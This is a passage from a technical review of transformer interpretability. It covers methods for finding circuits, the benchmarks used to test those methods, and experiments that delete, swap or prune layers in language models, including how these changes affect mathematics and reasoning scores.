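Relative depth is a better guide between pretrained models, as the matching layers of the two Qwen models suggest. It helps less with very small models. The induction head in a two-layer model has a relative depth of 0.5, which happens to match GPT-2 small, but a two-layer model has only two possible depths. Relative depth also doesn't reliably predict the depth of word assembly, which varies with positional encoding.

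Testing for the function avoids the problem. A researcher can run the repeated random sequences that Wang and colleagues used through a new model, score every head for previous-token attention and induction, and start the search from the heads that score highest. The circuit's later steps may differ even in a larger model of the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

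### Layers that build on each other

A search can also start from pairs of layers. Csordás and colleagues map which layers in Llama 3.1 70B directly use the output of which earlier ones. They subtract the contribution of layer s from the input to a later layer l,

h̃(l) = h(l) − (a(s) + m(s)),

and run layer l on the result. If c(l) is the layer's normal contribution, a(l) + m(l), and c̃(l) is its contribution after the subtraction, the local effect is

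‖c(l) − c̃(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖.

The change isn't passed on to any other layer. If layer 10 affects layer 30 only by changing layer 20, the map shows the pairs 10–20 and 20–30 but not 10–30. Skipping layer 10 would mix direct effects with indirect ones like this.

On maths word problems, the map of effects on later tokens shows a few strong pairs of layers among many weak ones. Csordás and colleagues interpret these pairs as signs of mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, like induction heads. The paired layers aren't always close together, just as layer 0 connects directly to layers 7 and 8 in the indirect-object circuit. Looking for each step only in the layer right after the previous one would miss such connections.

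The map is a limited guide to circuits. It treats each layer as a unit, so the researcher still has to find the heads or neurons involved. Subtracting a layer's whole contribution also works like zero ablation. If layer s writes massive activations, for example, later layers may react strongly because they have lost a constant. And the map shows which layers interact on a kind of text, but not which interactions a particular task needs.

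Matched prompts could help with the last two problems. A researcher could replace layer s's contribution with the one from the counterpart sentence instead of subtracting it. Constants that the two sentences share would then stay in place, and the pairs that remained strong would be those that pass on information about the names or the repetition.

### Testing search methods on known circuits

Nobody knows the complete circuit for any task in GPT-2 small, so researchers test methods for finding circuits on models whose circuits they have built themselves. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. The choice of baseline still matters in such a model, even though it doesn't combine tokens into words or predict general text.

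Miller and colleagues show this with a Tracr model that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its second-layer head receives only position information from the input embedding. This information is the same for every text of the same length, so resampling the connection changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. An earlier evaluation by Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the true circuit, although all three search methods it tested used or approximated resampling. The methods therefore seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling too, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

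Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench because Tracr models are unrealistic, with most of their weights and activations at zero. It contains 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. During training, the researchers swap a component's activations between inputs. The output must change as the known algorithm predicts if the component is in the circuit, and stay the same otherwise.

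In the 16 main models, components outside the circuit had almost no effect under resampling and mean ablation. Under zero ablation, the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs in one model, presumably because it supplied a constant. In another model, setting the circuit's components to zero changed no outputs, even though swapping their activations had changed every output. Zero ablation can therefore miss real parts of a circuit as well as add false ones.

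Apart from such constants, InterpBench avoids most of the difficulties of a pretrained model. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their models has one algorithmic circuit, whereas predicting text involves many subtasks. Their training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, while in a language model general components affect nearly every answer. Failure on InterpBench is therefore evidence against a search method, but success doesn't show that the method can distinguish a task's components from general ones.

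The ranking of methods may not carry over to language models either. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep, and did about as well as the best gradient-based method. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their models, which may explain why a simpler gradient-based method did poorly.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight cases to InterpBench and trains a graph neural network, a network that processes nodes and connections, to recognise circuits in models it hasn't seen. In preliminary results, the network performs competitively with methods that search each model from scratch. The paper also shows that the effect of changing one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component, so testing one connection at a time can give misleading results. However, a network trained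 only on models with little general processing has no opportunity to learn to exclude such processing from the circuits it identifies.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods on language models. One of its two tracks ranks methods by how well they find the components and connections behind a behaviour, using a private test set. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams with eight methods achieved notable gains in finding circuits in a competition based on the benchmark. The gains came from combining methods and from regularization, which adds constraints to the search.

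According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), both scores in this track are based on faithfulness to the full model, and hardly any benchmark tests whether researchers can explain what a circuit's components do. Faithfulness doesn't measure whether a circuit is specific to its task. A circuit that contains the first MLP can reproduce the behaviour very well even though every other task needs that MLP too. Benchmarks could add the comparison from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and measure how much removing each circuit damages unrelated tasks.

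A stricter test would need a model with both a known circuit and general processing. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that each implement many circuits. Researchers could also train such a model on ordinary text, so that it had to assemble words and produce a calibrated distribution. They could then count how many general components a search method wrongly includes in the known circuit.

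## What happens when layers are deleted, swapped or replaced

Researchers look for circuits by intervening on single heads, neurons or connections. They have also deleted whole layers, reordered them or replaced one with another, without retraining the model. These experiments are too coarse to find a circuit, but they show how much layers depend on each other.

### Removing or swapping one layer at a time

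Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They tested 16 models with 12 to 48 layers from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), using one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

According to the abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the models kept 72% to 95% of their top-prediction accuracy. In the detailed results, accuracy means agreement with the intact model, so a changed prediction counts as a loss even if the new token is correct. These results cover every layer of the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. For the other eight models, Lad and colleagues report the effect on three benchmarks, which show a similar trend.

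The abstract doesn't specify which layers the range covers, but it can't include the first, because deleting or swapping that layer was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than concentrating it on one.

Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order.

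The results for the last layer are harder to interpret. Swapping it with the layer before severely damaged the predictions of some models, while the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. The damaged models are probably Pythia models, since the detailed results cover only GPT-2 and Pythia. Yet in the 2023 deletion test by Belrose and colleagues, only the first of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers was crucial. The model can apparently work without its last layer, but may fail when that layer runs one step early.

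### Why a swap usually does less damage

Suppose one layer adds f(h) to the residual stream h, and the next layer adds g of the result. Together they produce

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)).

If f(h) is small, the second layer's output is approximately

g(h + f(h)) ≈ g(h) + J_g f(h),

where J_g is the Jacobian of g, a matrix that describes how g's output responds to small changes in its input. The term J_g f is therefore the second layer's response to what the first one wrote. With f and g short for f(h) and g(h), the interventions compare as follows:

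| What runs | Approximate result | Intact result minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers in order | h + f + g + J_g f | 0 |
| First layer deleted | h + g | f + J_g f |
| Second layer deleted | h + f | g + J_g f |
| Layers swapped | h + f + g + J_f g | J_g f − J_f g |
| First layer replaced with a copy of the second | h + 2g + J_g g | (f − g) + J_g (f − g) |

Deleting the first layer removes its output and the second layer's response to that output. Swapping the two layers keeps both f and g and changes only how each layer responds to the other's output. If neither layer depends much on what the other adds, these responses are small and the swap does little harm.

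For example, suppose the stream has four slots, a, b, p and q, with a = b = 1 and p = q = 0. In both cases, the first layer copies a into p. The second layer then copies b into q in the independent case, and p into q in the serial case.

| What runs | Independent case: p, q | Serial case: p, q |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers in order | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Layers swapped | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First layer deleted | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
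| Second layer deleted | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the serial case, the swapped model copies p while p is still empty. If the answer depends on q, swapping the layers is as bad as deleting the second one.

Swapping the tree-search model's first two layers should make it fail in the same way, because layer 1 would search for the goal's edge before any position held a complete edge.

Swapping two of the climbing layers might do much less damage than deleting one. If both layers computed exactly the same function, swapping them would change nothing, even though the second climbing step needs the result of the first. Deleting either layer would still remove a step. A swap that doesn't hurt performance therefore shows that the order of the two layers doesn't matter, but not that they work independently.

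Swapping adjacent layers also preserves most of the layer order. If layers 10 and 11 are swapped, both still run after layer 9 and before layer 12, so a mechanism that connects layer 10 to layer 30 still runs in the same order. In GPT-2 small, swapping layers 4 and 5 would move one of the two previous-token heads after the induction heads in layer 5 and leave the other before them.

Swaps may also do less harm than deletions because they mostly keep the constants that later layers depend on, while deletion removes them. Mean-ablating each layer would show how much of the difference in harm comes from losing these constants.

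The approximation suggests why Pythia's last layer could be safe to delete but harmful to swap with the layer before it. Deleting it is harmless if its output hardly affects the token scores. After a swap, however, the second-to-last layer has to process that output, which it never received in training. Its response, J_f g, could be large and affect the scores strongly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the approximation becomes unreliable when either layer makes a large change.

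### Rearranging many layers at once

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole blocks of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2-7B. They kept the first and last layers in place and varied the size of the block from a few layers to nearly the whole model. The table lists their main changes from most to least harmful, judged by the median over five benchmarks:

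| Change | How the middle layers run |
|---|---|
| Centre layer repeated | A copy of the central layer replaces each of them |
| Skipped | None of them runs |
| Parallel | All receive the same input, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs |
| Reversed | From last to first |
| Random order | In a shuffled order, with results averaged over ten shuffles |
| Parallel, three passes | Like parallel, but the average goes through the same layers twice more |

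Running the layers in the wrong order was better than skipping them, so layers can still contribute when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Random order also did less harm than reversal. Reversing a block of ten layers puts all 45 pairs in the wrong order, while shuffling it misorders half of them on average. If each misordered pair adds a small error J_g f − J_f g, reversal should do more damage.

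The model fails when copies of the centre layer replace the other middle layers, which shows that the middle layers don't all do the same thing. Ten copies in a row add roughly the same vector ten times, while the intact model adds ten different vectors. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that this repetition makes the hidden states drift away from those the later layers normally receive.

They conclude from the benefit of extra passes that some layers contribute only when they get the right input, like a painter who adds wheels once someone else has painted a car. But the averaging may explain much of this benefit. If M layers each output h + f_i(h), the average is

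h + (1/M) Σ_i f_i(h).

When ten layers run in parallel and their contributions are averaged, each layer contributes only a tenth of its usual amount, so a single pass is closer to skipping the block than to running it normally. Each further pass adds roughly another tenth of each layer's usual contribution. This would explain why the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole model ran in parallel. Summing the contributions instead of averaging them would show whether the layers also depend on each other's results.

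Scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes. Scores on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell more slowly. In one GSM8K problem about the price of clothes, the model with parallel layers set up the right multiplications but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues infer that mathematics and reasoning depend more on the order of layers. That is plausible, but scores on the same benchmarks also fell fastest when layers were skipped, which leaves the remaining layers in order. Perhaps these tasks are more sensitive to any damage. To distinguish these explanations, one could measure how much of the score lost by skipping a block returns on each benchmark when the block runs in reverse instead. If order matters more for mathematics, less of the lost score should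 return on GSM8K.

Skipping the same proportion of middle layers had similar effects in Llama 2-13B and Llama 2-70B, and Mistral-7B closely resembled Llama 2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. This is compatible with the deletion results of Belrose and colleagues, who removed only one layer at a time, and suggests that a model can tolerate losing a single layer but still perform badly when its layers are reordered.

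### Replacing a layer is a different test

Two layers may be called interchangeable because one can replace the other, or because they can swap positions. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares tests of these two properties. The replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one function runs twice and the other not at all. The interchange test swaps the two layers' weights, so that both functions still run. Each test measures the KL divergence between the intact and altered models' next-token distributions. For replacement, Garcia copies the weights in each direction and uses the larger value.

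For neighbouring layers, under the earlier approximation, replacement produces an error that depends on f − g, while interchange produces J_g f − J_f g, so the two tests can give different results. Two layers that write very different things but are unaffected by each other's output would fail the replacement test and pass the interchange test.

In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the two tests agree. Garcia calculated the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers on 100 short prompts. It was below 0.05 for 18 pairs and below 0.10 for 98 pairs (35.5%). The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036, and nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8. Layers 0 and 1 were 2.60 apart. Garcia reports a distance above 2.0 for every pair that includes the last layer, but also a distance below 0.10 for every neighbouring pair except layers 0 and 1, and these results contradict each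 other for the last two layers.

A small replacement distance doesn't show that two layers compute the same thing. If both write very little, f − g is small even if they write different things. Deleting the layer as well would help to distinguish a layer that writes little from one with a real duplicate, since deleting the former should have little effect, while deleting the latter may have a larger one.

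The tests give different results in Qwen3-8B, where replacement distances are much larger. They average 1.13 across 32 of the model's 35 pairs of neighbouring layers. Garcia excluded the other three pairs because the divergence wasn't finite in one direction. Two of these, 5–6 and 6–7, include layer 6, which writes the model's massive activations. Replacing that layer's weights removes those activations, and copying its weights into another layer may cause them to be written twice, which could explain why the divergence wasn't finite.

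Garcia then used the distances to choose layers for removal. In Qwen3-8B, choosing by interchange was several times safer than choosing by replacement for the same number of removed layers. The paper also compares interchange with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' representations are:

| Layers removed from Qwen3-8B | Rise in perplexity, chosen by CKA | Rise in perplexity, chosen by interchange |
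|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 10.2% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, using interchange to choose which layers to delete worked no better than using replacement, although the interchange distances were smaller. It is somewhat surprising that interchange can predict the effect of a deletion, because swapping two layers can have little effect even when both are necessary. A layer that adds little to the residual stream is easy to swap or delete, which may be why interchange worked in Qwen3-8B.

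The gap between the two distances grew during training in Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, mostly for layers close to each other. Some growth is expected because an untrained model usually gives a nearly uniform distribution whichever layers it runs, so both distances start close to zero. Garcia suggests that layers in a trained model can amplify the error from a replacement while responding only slightly to a changed order. The gap was negligible in models with absolute position embeddings and largest in deep, well-trained models with rotary ones. But in controlled runs, it varied more with depth, training time and the distance between the layers than with the type of encoding.

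### How far the effects of a missing layer spread

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the relative change in each later layer's contribution, using ten GSM8K problems. They let the change pass through the rest of the model, which they did not do when mapping direct effects between layers. They used the largest value over all tokens and problems because a layer might be needed only rarely.

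Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half, although layers in both halves were about equally important for the model's output. In the approximation, a late layer's own contribution f matters, but the response of the layers after it, J_g f, is small. Deleting a late layer should therefore mainly remove that layer's own contribution, and swapping two late layers should have little effect.

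The researchers isolated a layer's effect on future tokens by skipping it only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring changes only after that position. Skipping layers in the second half this way had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top, so later attention sublayers apparently make little use of what these layers write at earlier positions.

The structure of a transformer partly explains this result. A layer can affect later positions within a pass only through the attention sublayers that follow it. The last layer has none after it, and layers near the end have only a few. But layer 40 of 80 has about 40 layers after it, so this limit doesn't explain why the effect becomes so weak from the middle of the model on.

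The strong effects in the first half seem to conflict with the results of Lad and colleagues, whose models tolerated deletions in much of the first half too. Several differences could explain this. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of general text, while a single token in one maths problem can make a maximum high. A later layer's contribution can also change a lot without affecting the predicted token. Llama 3.1 70B also has ten times as many parameters as the largest model that Lad and colleagues tested.

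### Why models tolerate missing layers

Residual connections help explain why networks can tolerate the loss of a layer. Veit and colleagues, whose work Belrose and colleagues summarise, found that image-recognition networks with residual connections tolerated the deletion of single layers, while networks without them didn't. Veit and colleagues describe residual networks as ensembles of relatively shallow networks. A signal can pass through each layer or bypass it, so each added layer doubles the number of possible paths. A network with 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, paths.

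Deleting a layer removes half of these paths but may remove very little of the signal. Suppose each layer adds 5% to the signal it receives. The 32 layers then multiply the signal by 1.05³², or about 4.76. Paths through three layers or fewer supply 94% of that total, although the average path passes through 16 layers. Deleting one layer lowers the total to 1.05³¹, or about 4.54, a loss of less than 5%.

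Real layers do more than scale their input, and a short path can be indispensable. An induction head needs a path through only two layers, but it fails if either is missing. A model can also fail this way despite having residual connections. In the serial example with slots a, p and q, which has them, q stays empty when either layer is missing. Residual connections also don't explain why the first layer is an exception, since they bypass it in the same way as any other. A likelier reason is that every later layer learned to work with a stream that contains the first layer's output.

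A second explanation is that each layer makes only a small improvement. If F_j is what layer j adds and ℒ is the loss, the final loss is approximately

ℒ(h(L)) ≈ ℒ(h(l)) + Σ_j F_j · ∇ℒ(h(j)),

where the sum runs over the remaining layers. A negative term means that layer j lowers the loss, and deleting that layer would cost roughly its own term. Belrose and colleagues measured the angle between F_j and the gradient in Pythia 6.9B. For every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, but this is still far more than one would expect from random vectors with so many dimensions.

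This supports gradual refinement, but layers could still work together in circuits. With a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's contribution lies along the gradient, and the rest could include intermediate results for later layers. Small updates also explain tolerance better in the second half of a model like Llama 3.1 70B than in the first, because layers in the second half add less relative to the residual stream.

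Self-repair is a third possibility. McGrath and colleagues call it the "hydra effect", and Rushing and Nanda have studied it further. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are a clear example. For whole layers, self-repair would mean that J_g f points partly against f. Suppose a layer raises the right token's score by 2, and the next layer normally responds by lowering it by 0.5. Deleting the first layer then lowers the score by only 1.5. This is plausible because Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often counteract each other. The second layer needn't be a backup, since it may only be correcting an excess that disappears when the first layer is deleted.

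Normalization can also compensate automatically for a deleted layer. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and the deleted layer would have added a vector of length 5 at a right angle to it, the total length falls from 11.2 to 10. The final normalization therefore makes everything that remains about 12% larger than it would have been with the layer in place.

To measure self-repair, researchers could run the model twice with the same layer deleted, once normally and once while forcing every later layer to add what it added in the intact model. The second run loses only the deleted layer's direct contribution. If the normal run does less damage, later layers compensate for the loss, and if it does more, they make it worse. Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers change, which doesn't show whether the change helps.

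Training could also encourage redundancy directly. Dropout discourages dependence on any single part of a model, as does LayerDrop, which skips whole layers at random during training. The modular addition models that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout did use more frequencies. But the networks that Veit and colleagues studied tolerated deletions even when no layers were skipped in training, so layer skipping isn't necessary for that tolerance. Ordinary dropout may still add to a model's robustness. Its effect could be measured by training two language models that differ only in whether they use dropout, then deleting the same layers from both.

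## What a layer-skipping result shows about a layer's importance

Suppose one token in 200 uses a pretrained model's circuit for addition. If deleting a layer destroys this circuit and does no other harm, the model's predictions will still agree with the intact model's at least 99.5% of the time on average. Lad and colleagues measured this average agreement, and by that measure the layer would look almost useless. In a model trained only on addition, every scored token may use the circuit, so destroying it could lower accuracy from 100% to chance, or 0.9% with 113 possible answers.

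If a share q of the scored tokens uses a circuit, and destroying it changes a share s of those predictions, agreement falls by q × s. In a pretrained model, a small fall may only mean that q is small. In a task-dedicated model, q is often close to 1, so the fall mostly reflects s. But q can also be small in a task-dedicated model. The tree-search model needs its last climbing step only for long paths, so losing that step would barely lower agreement on a test with mostly short paths.

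Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it dilutes large errors on a few of them in the same way. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing a single layer from Llama 2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested. Owen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.13 for this model on Wikipedia text. From there, a rise of 0.5 adds about 0.09 to the average loss per token, while guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4. Removing a layer could therefore reduce the model to guessing on almost 1% of tokens, even if it had predicted all of those perfectly before, and perplexity would still rise by less than 0.5.

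### Good general scores, failed mathematics

Pruning studies, which remove layers to make models smaller and faster, can test this reasoning. If general scores hide losses on particular tasks, some pruned models should keep their general scores but fail at specific tasks.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. From each model they removed the block of neighbouring layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text so that the remaining layers could adapt to the gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed fairly flat and then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came at these points:

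| Models | Share of layers removed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Llama 2-70B got worse at GSM8K's maths word problems with any amount of pruning. The average loss on web text did not reveal even the collapse in MMLU accuracy, which fell to chance when between 40% and 50% of the layers were removed. After fine-tuning, this loss rose slowly and smoothly until at least 80% of the layers were gone.

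Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, found a sharper contrast in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model that can write long chains of reasoning before it answers. MMLU accuracy declined gradually as they removed layers, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing one layer. Its opening example describes a collapse on AIME24, but in the main experiments Qwen3-8B still benefits from longer reasoning after losing one layer and stops benefiting after losing two or three. In a later test, the model without one layer still solved 43% to 48% of the AIME24 problems, averaged over three pruning methods. Differences in pruning methods and settings may explain the inconsistency. AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three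 percentage points.

In other models, single layers can matter a great deal for mathematics. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, deleted one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mathematics scores dropped by 60% to 80% without certain layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. The same layers stood out in versions of the models that had been further trained in different ways. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. That range presumably leaves out the earliest layers, because the models couldn't write coherent text without them.

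### The scoring method

Which layers look important can depend on how the answers are scored, even when the questions are the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate text until they reached an answer, deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial drops.

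The difference can't come from the questions, and it may not come from reasoning, because a model may still prefer the right answer but fail to write it in the required form. Scoring the probabilities of the permitted answers doesn't detect this failure, while scoring generated text may count it as lost knowledge.

Confidence, which late layers adjust, can also change without affecting accuracy. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention sublayers from five models and found that calibration often got worse even where accuracy was stable. Accuracy sometimes rose, as when removing one attention sublayer from Llama 2-7B raised its score on classifying film reviews from 62.3% to 78.0%. Perhaps the deletion reduced a bias towards one of the two answer words. A sublayer's effect on a benchmark therefore doesn't always measure what it contributes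 to the task.

### Lost computation or accumulated errors

Mathematics benchmarks also require longer answers than multiple-choice tests, which can magnify a small loss. If each step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the answer, a solution with n steps is right with probability pⁿ. Suppose pruning lowers p from 99% to 95%:

| Steps | Correct before pruning | Correct after pruning |
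|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

Accuracy would nearly collapse on a benchmark with 50-step solutions, even though pruning had lowered accuracy on each step by only four percentage points. Models can sometimes catch their own mistakes, which would reduce the effect, but pruning may weaken this ability too. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted how often s1.1-7B, another reasoning model, checked its results on AIME24. After they removed one layer, the average fell from 2.2 checks per problem to 0.9.

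Gromov and colleagues tried to separate the effect of answer length from that of content by having the pruned Llama 2-70B write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat over a wide range of pruning, so longer answers alone didn't make the model sensitive to pruning. But this is a weak test, because writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, which suggests the model may not rely much on that reasoning.

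Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They asked 200 questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer, allowing the digits 0 to 9, so errors couldn't accumulate across tokens. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially, and the deletions that did so matched those that hurt performance on GSM8K.

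The researchers also measured how repetitive the models' longer texts became. Removing a layer can disturb a model's text without harming its mathematics, and vice versa. Text quality stayed largely intact around the layers whose removal hurt Llama and Qwen most in mathematics and coding. When layer 24 of Mistral was deleted, the model kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its task scores didn't drop.

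This is good evidence that some deletions damage arithmetic itself. In one example, a pruned model set up a problem about chickens and eggs correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. However, a mistake like the first one also makes every later step wrong, so damaged arithmetic and accumulated errors can both contribute to a low GSM8K score. Researchers could separate the two by correcting every wrong intermediate result before the model continues. The increase in score would show how much of the loss came from carrying errors forward.

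### What retraining recovers

Shrestha and colleagues then removed about a quarter of the layers from three models and retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K. The training data consisted of about 54,000 solutions written by the intact versions. Before retraining, Llama solved 0.9% of the test problems and Qwen 2.1%. The best results afterwards were:

| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Pruned and retrained |
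|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 of 28 | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Retraining restored much of the lost performance in Llama and Qwen, but no model returned to its original level. On the one-token arithmetic test, Llama reached about 50% after more general retraining, compared with 60% before pruning.

In the main experiments, which used general instructions instead of GSM8K problems, multiple-choice scores recovered better than scores on generated answers. One pruned and retrained Llama kept 90% of its original multiple-choice accuracy but only 63% of its performance on generation tasks. Part of this gap arises because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, while guessing rarely produces a correct program or solution. In another experiment, Llama scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is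 no better than chance but counts as keeping 36% of its original accuracy. Subtracting chance from the scores before and after pruning lowers the 90% to about 76% and roughly halves the gap. Much of this reduction comes from one test on which even the intact model scores not far above chance.

Task type doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either. The same Llama model kept about 76% of its score on GSM8K and 75% on summarisation, but only 39% on one of the two coding tests.

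Longer training doesn't necessarily restore arithmetic. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues report that accuracy on the one-token test fell from 58% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and that further fine-tuning didn't restore it. Yet the fine-tuned model solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems. One possible reason is that the one-token test requires two calculations in a single pass, for which half the layers may be too few, whereas the model can write out the steps of a GSM8K problem. A test with one calculation per question would help check this. Minitron's developers also reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so the released version doesn't show how much ability can be recovered.

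Wang, Lyu and colleagues found that retraining a model after deleting layers can stop most of its looping without fully restoring its reasoning. They counted a text as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. With one common pruning method, the share of looping texts from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% after one layer was deleted and to 100% after two. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples reduced loops to almost zero, but accuracy after two or three deletions remained well below that of the intact model, so looping can't fully explain the failures.

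Recovery doesn't show that the deleted layer was useless in the intact model, because training can change other layers so that they perform its function. Failure to recover shows only that this amount and type of training wasn't enough. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible.

### When a fatal deletion misleads

A task can fail when a layer is removed even if that layer doesn't contain the task's algorithm. An early layer may instead convert the input into a form that every later layer depends on. Nepal and colleagues found that deleting layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama left the models unable to write coherent text. Such a model also fails at mathematics, but that failure doesn't show that the deleted layer was specific to mathematics.

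Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K dropped sharply without layer 6, 23 or 35, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. They interpret the drops as evidence that reasoning depends on particular middle and late layers, but layers 6 and 35 could be essential for GSM8K without doing any mathematics. Layer 6 produces the model's massive activations, and losing them can disrupt general processing. Layer 35 is the last layer, so every generated token passes through it on the way to the output. Researchers could test the first explanation by restoring the average massive activations after deleting layer 6. To test the second, they could check whether the model without layer 35 can still write ordinary text about as long as a GSM8K answer.

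Layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B is a better candidate for a specialised layer, because the model's language remains fluent without it. But Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting it also sharply increased mismatched brackets in code, so its role isn't limited to mathematics. The layer may use one computation for both arithmetic and bracket matching, or a separate mechanism for each.

A known circuit can help explain why a layer matters. In Llama 3 8B, attention heads in layers 15 and 16 move the numbers being added to the position where the model answers. Deleting layer 15 from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B could break this transfer. If so, deleting layer 16 should do similar damage, but Nepal and colleagues single out layers 15 and 18. The overlap at layer 15 is a reason to examine its attention heads, but the deletion results alone don't confirm that the two models use the same circuit for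 word problems.

Finer interventions have the same problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests models fine-tuned on tasks such as matching two types of brackets. At each layer, the researchers removed the direction that a linear probe used to read a relevant quantity, then removed random directions and compared the damage. They conclude that in the shallower half of the networks, the damage can't be interpreted without this comparison. If removing random directions causes similar harm, the result shows that the layer is sensitive, but not that the chosen direction is special.

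Ablation results can also be misread in small models. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that in most runs of two-layer models trained on addition, ablating the last MLP hurts accuracy on all kinds of sums, including those without carries. A researcher who tested only sums with carries could wrongly conclude that this MLP only handles carrying. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives another example from small transformers that retrieve the value for a given key. In one of them, patching the first MLP's output alone is enough to change the answer, but ablating the same site leads to a different conclusion about its role.

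### Deletion in models trained on one task

The dilution calculation suggests that task-dedicated models should look more fragile than pretrained models when they lose a layer. No published study seems to have tested this prediction by deleting or swapping layers in both kinds of model on the same task, and related experiments give some reasons to doubt it.

The closest evidence comes from transformers that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports the effects of skipping, repeating or swapping layers in several of these models. The models were most sensitive to changes in early layers. They tolerated changes to middle and later layers, and often recovered from the damage in subsequent layers. In one family of models, the last layer also mattered for predicting numbers, possibly because the output has up to 5,000 bins.

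These models don't read text, so word assembly can't explain why their early layers are sensitive. Belrose and colleagues note that the first layer is also unusually important in image-recognition networks. This may be because later layers rely on it there too. But handling many kinds of tables is a broader task than addition, so a table model's tolerance of skipped layers doesn't establish how a model that only adds would behave.

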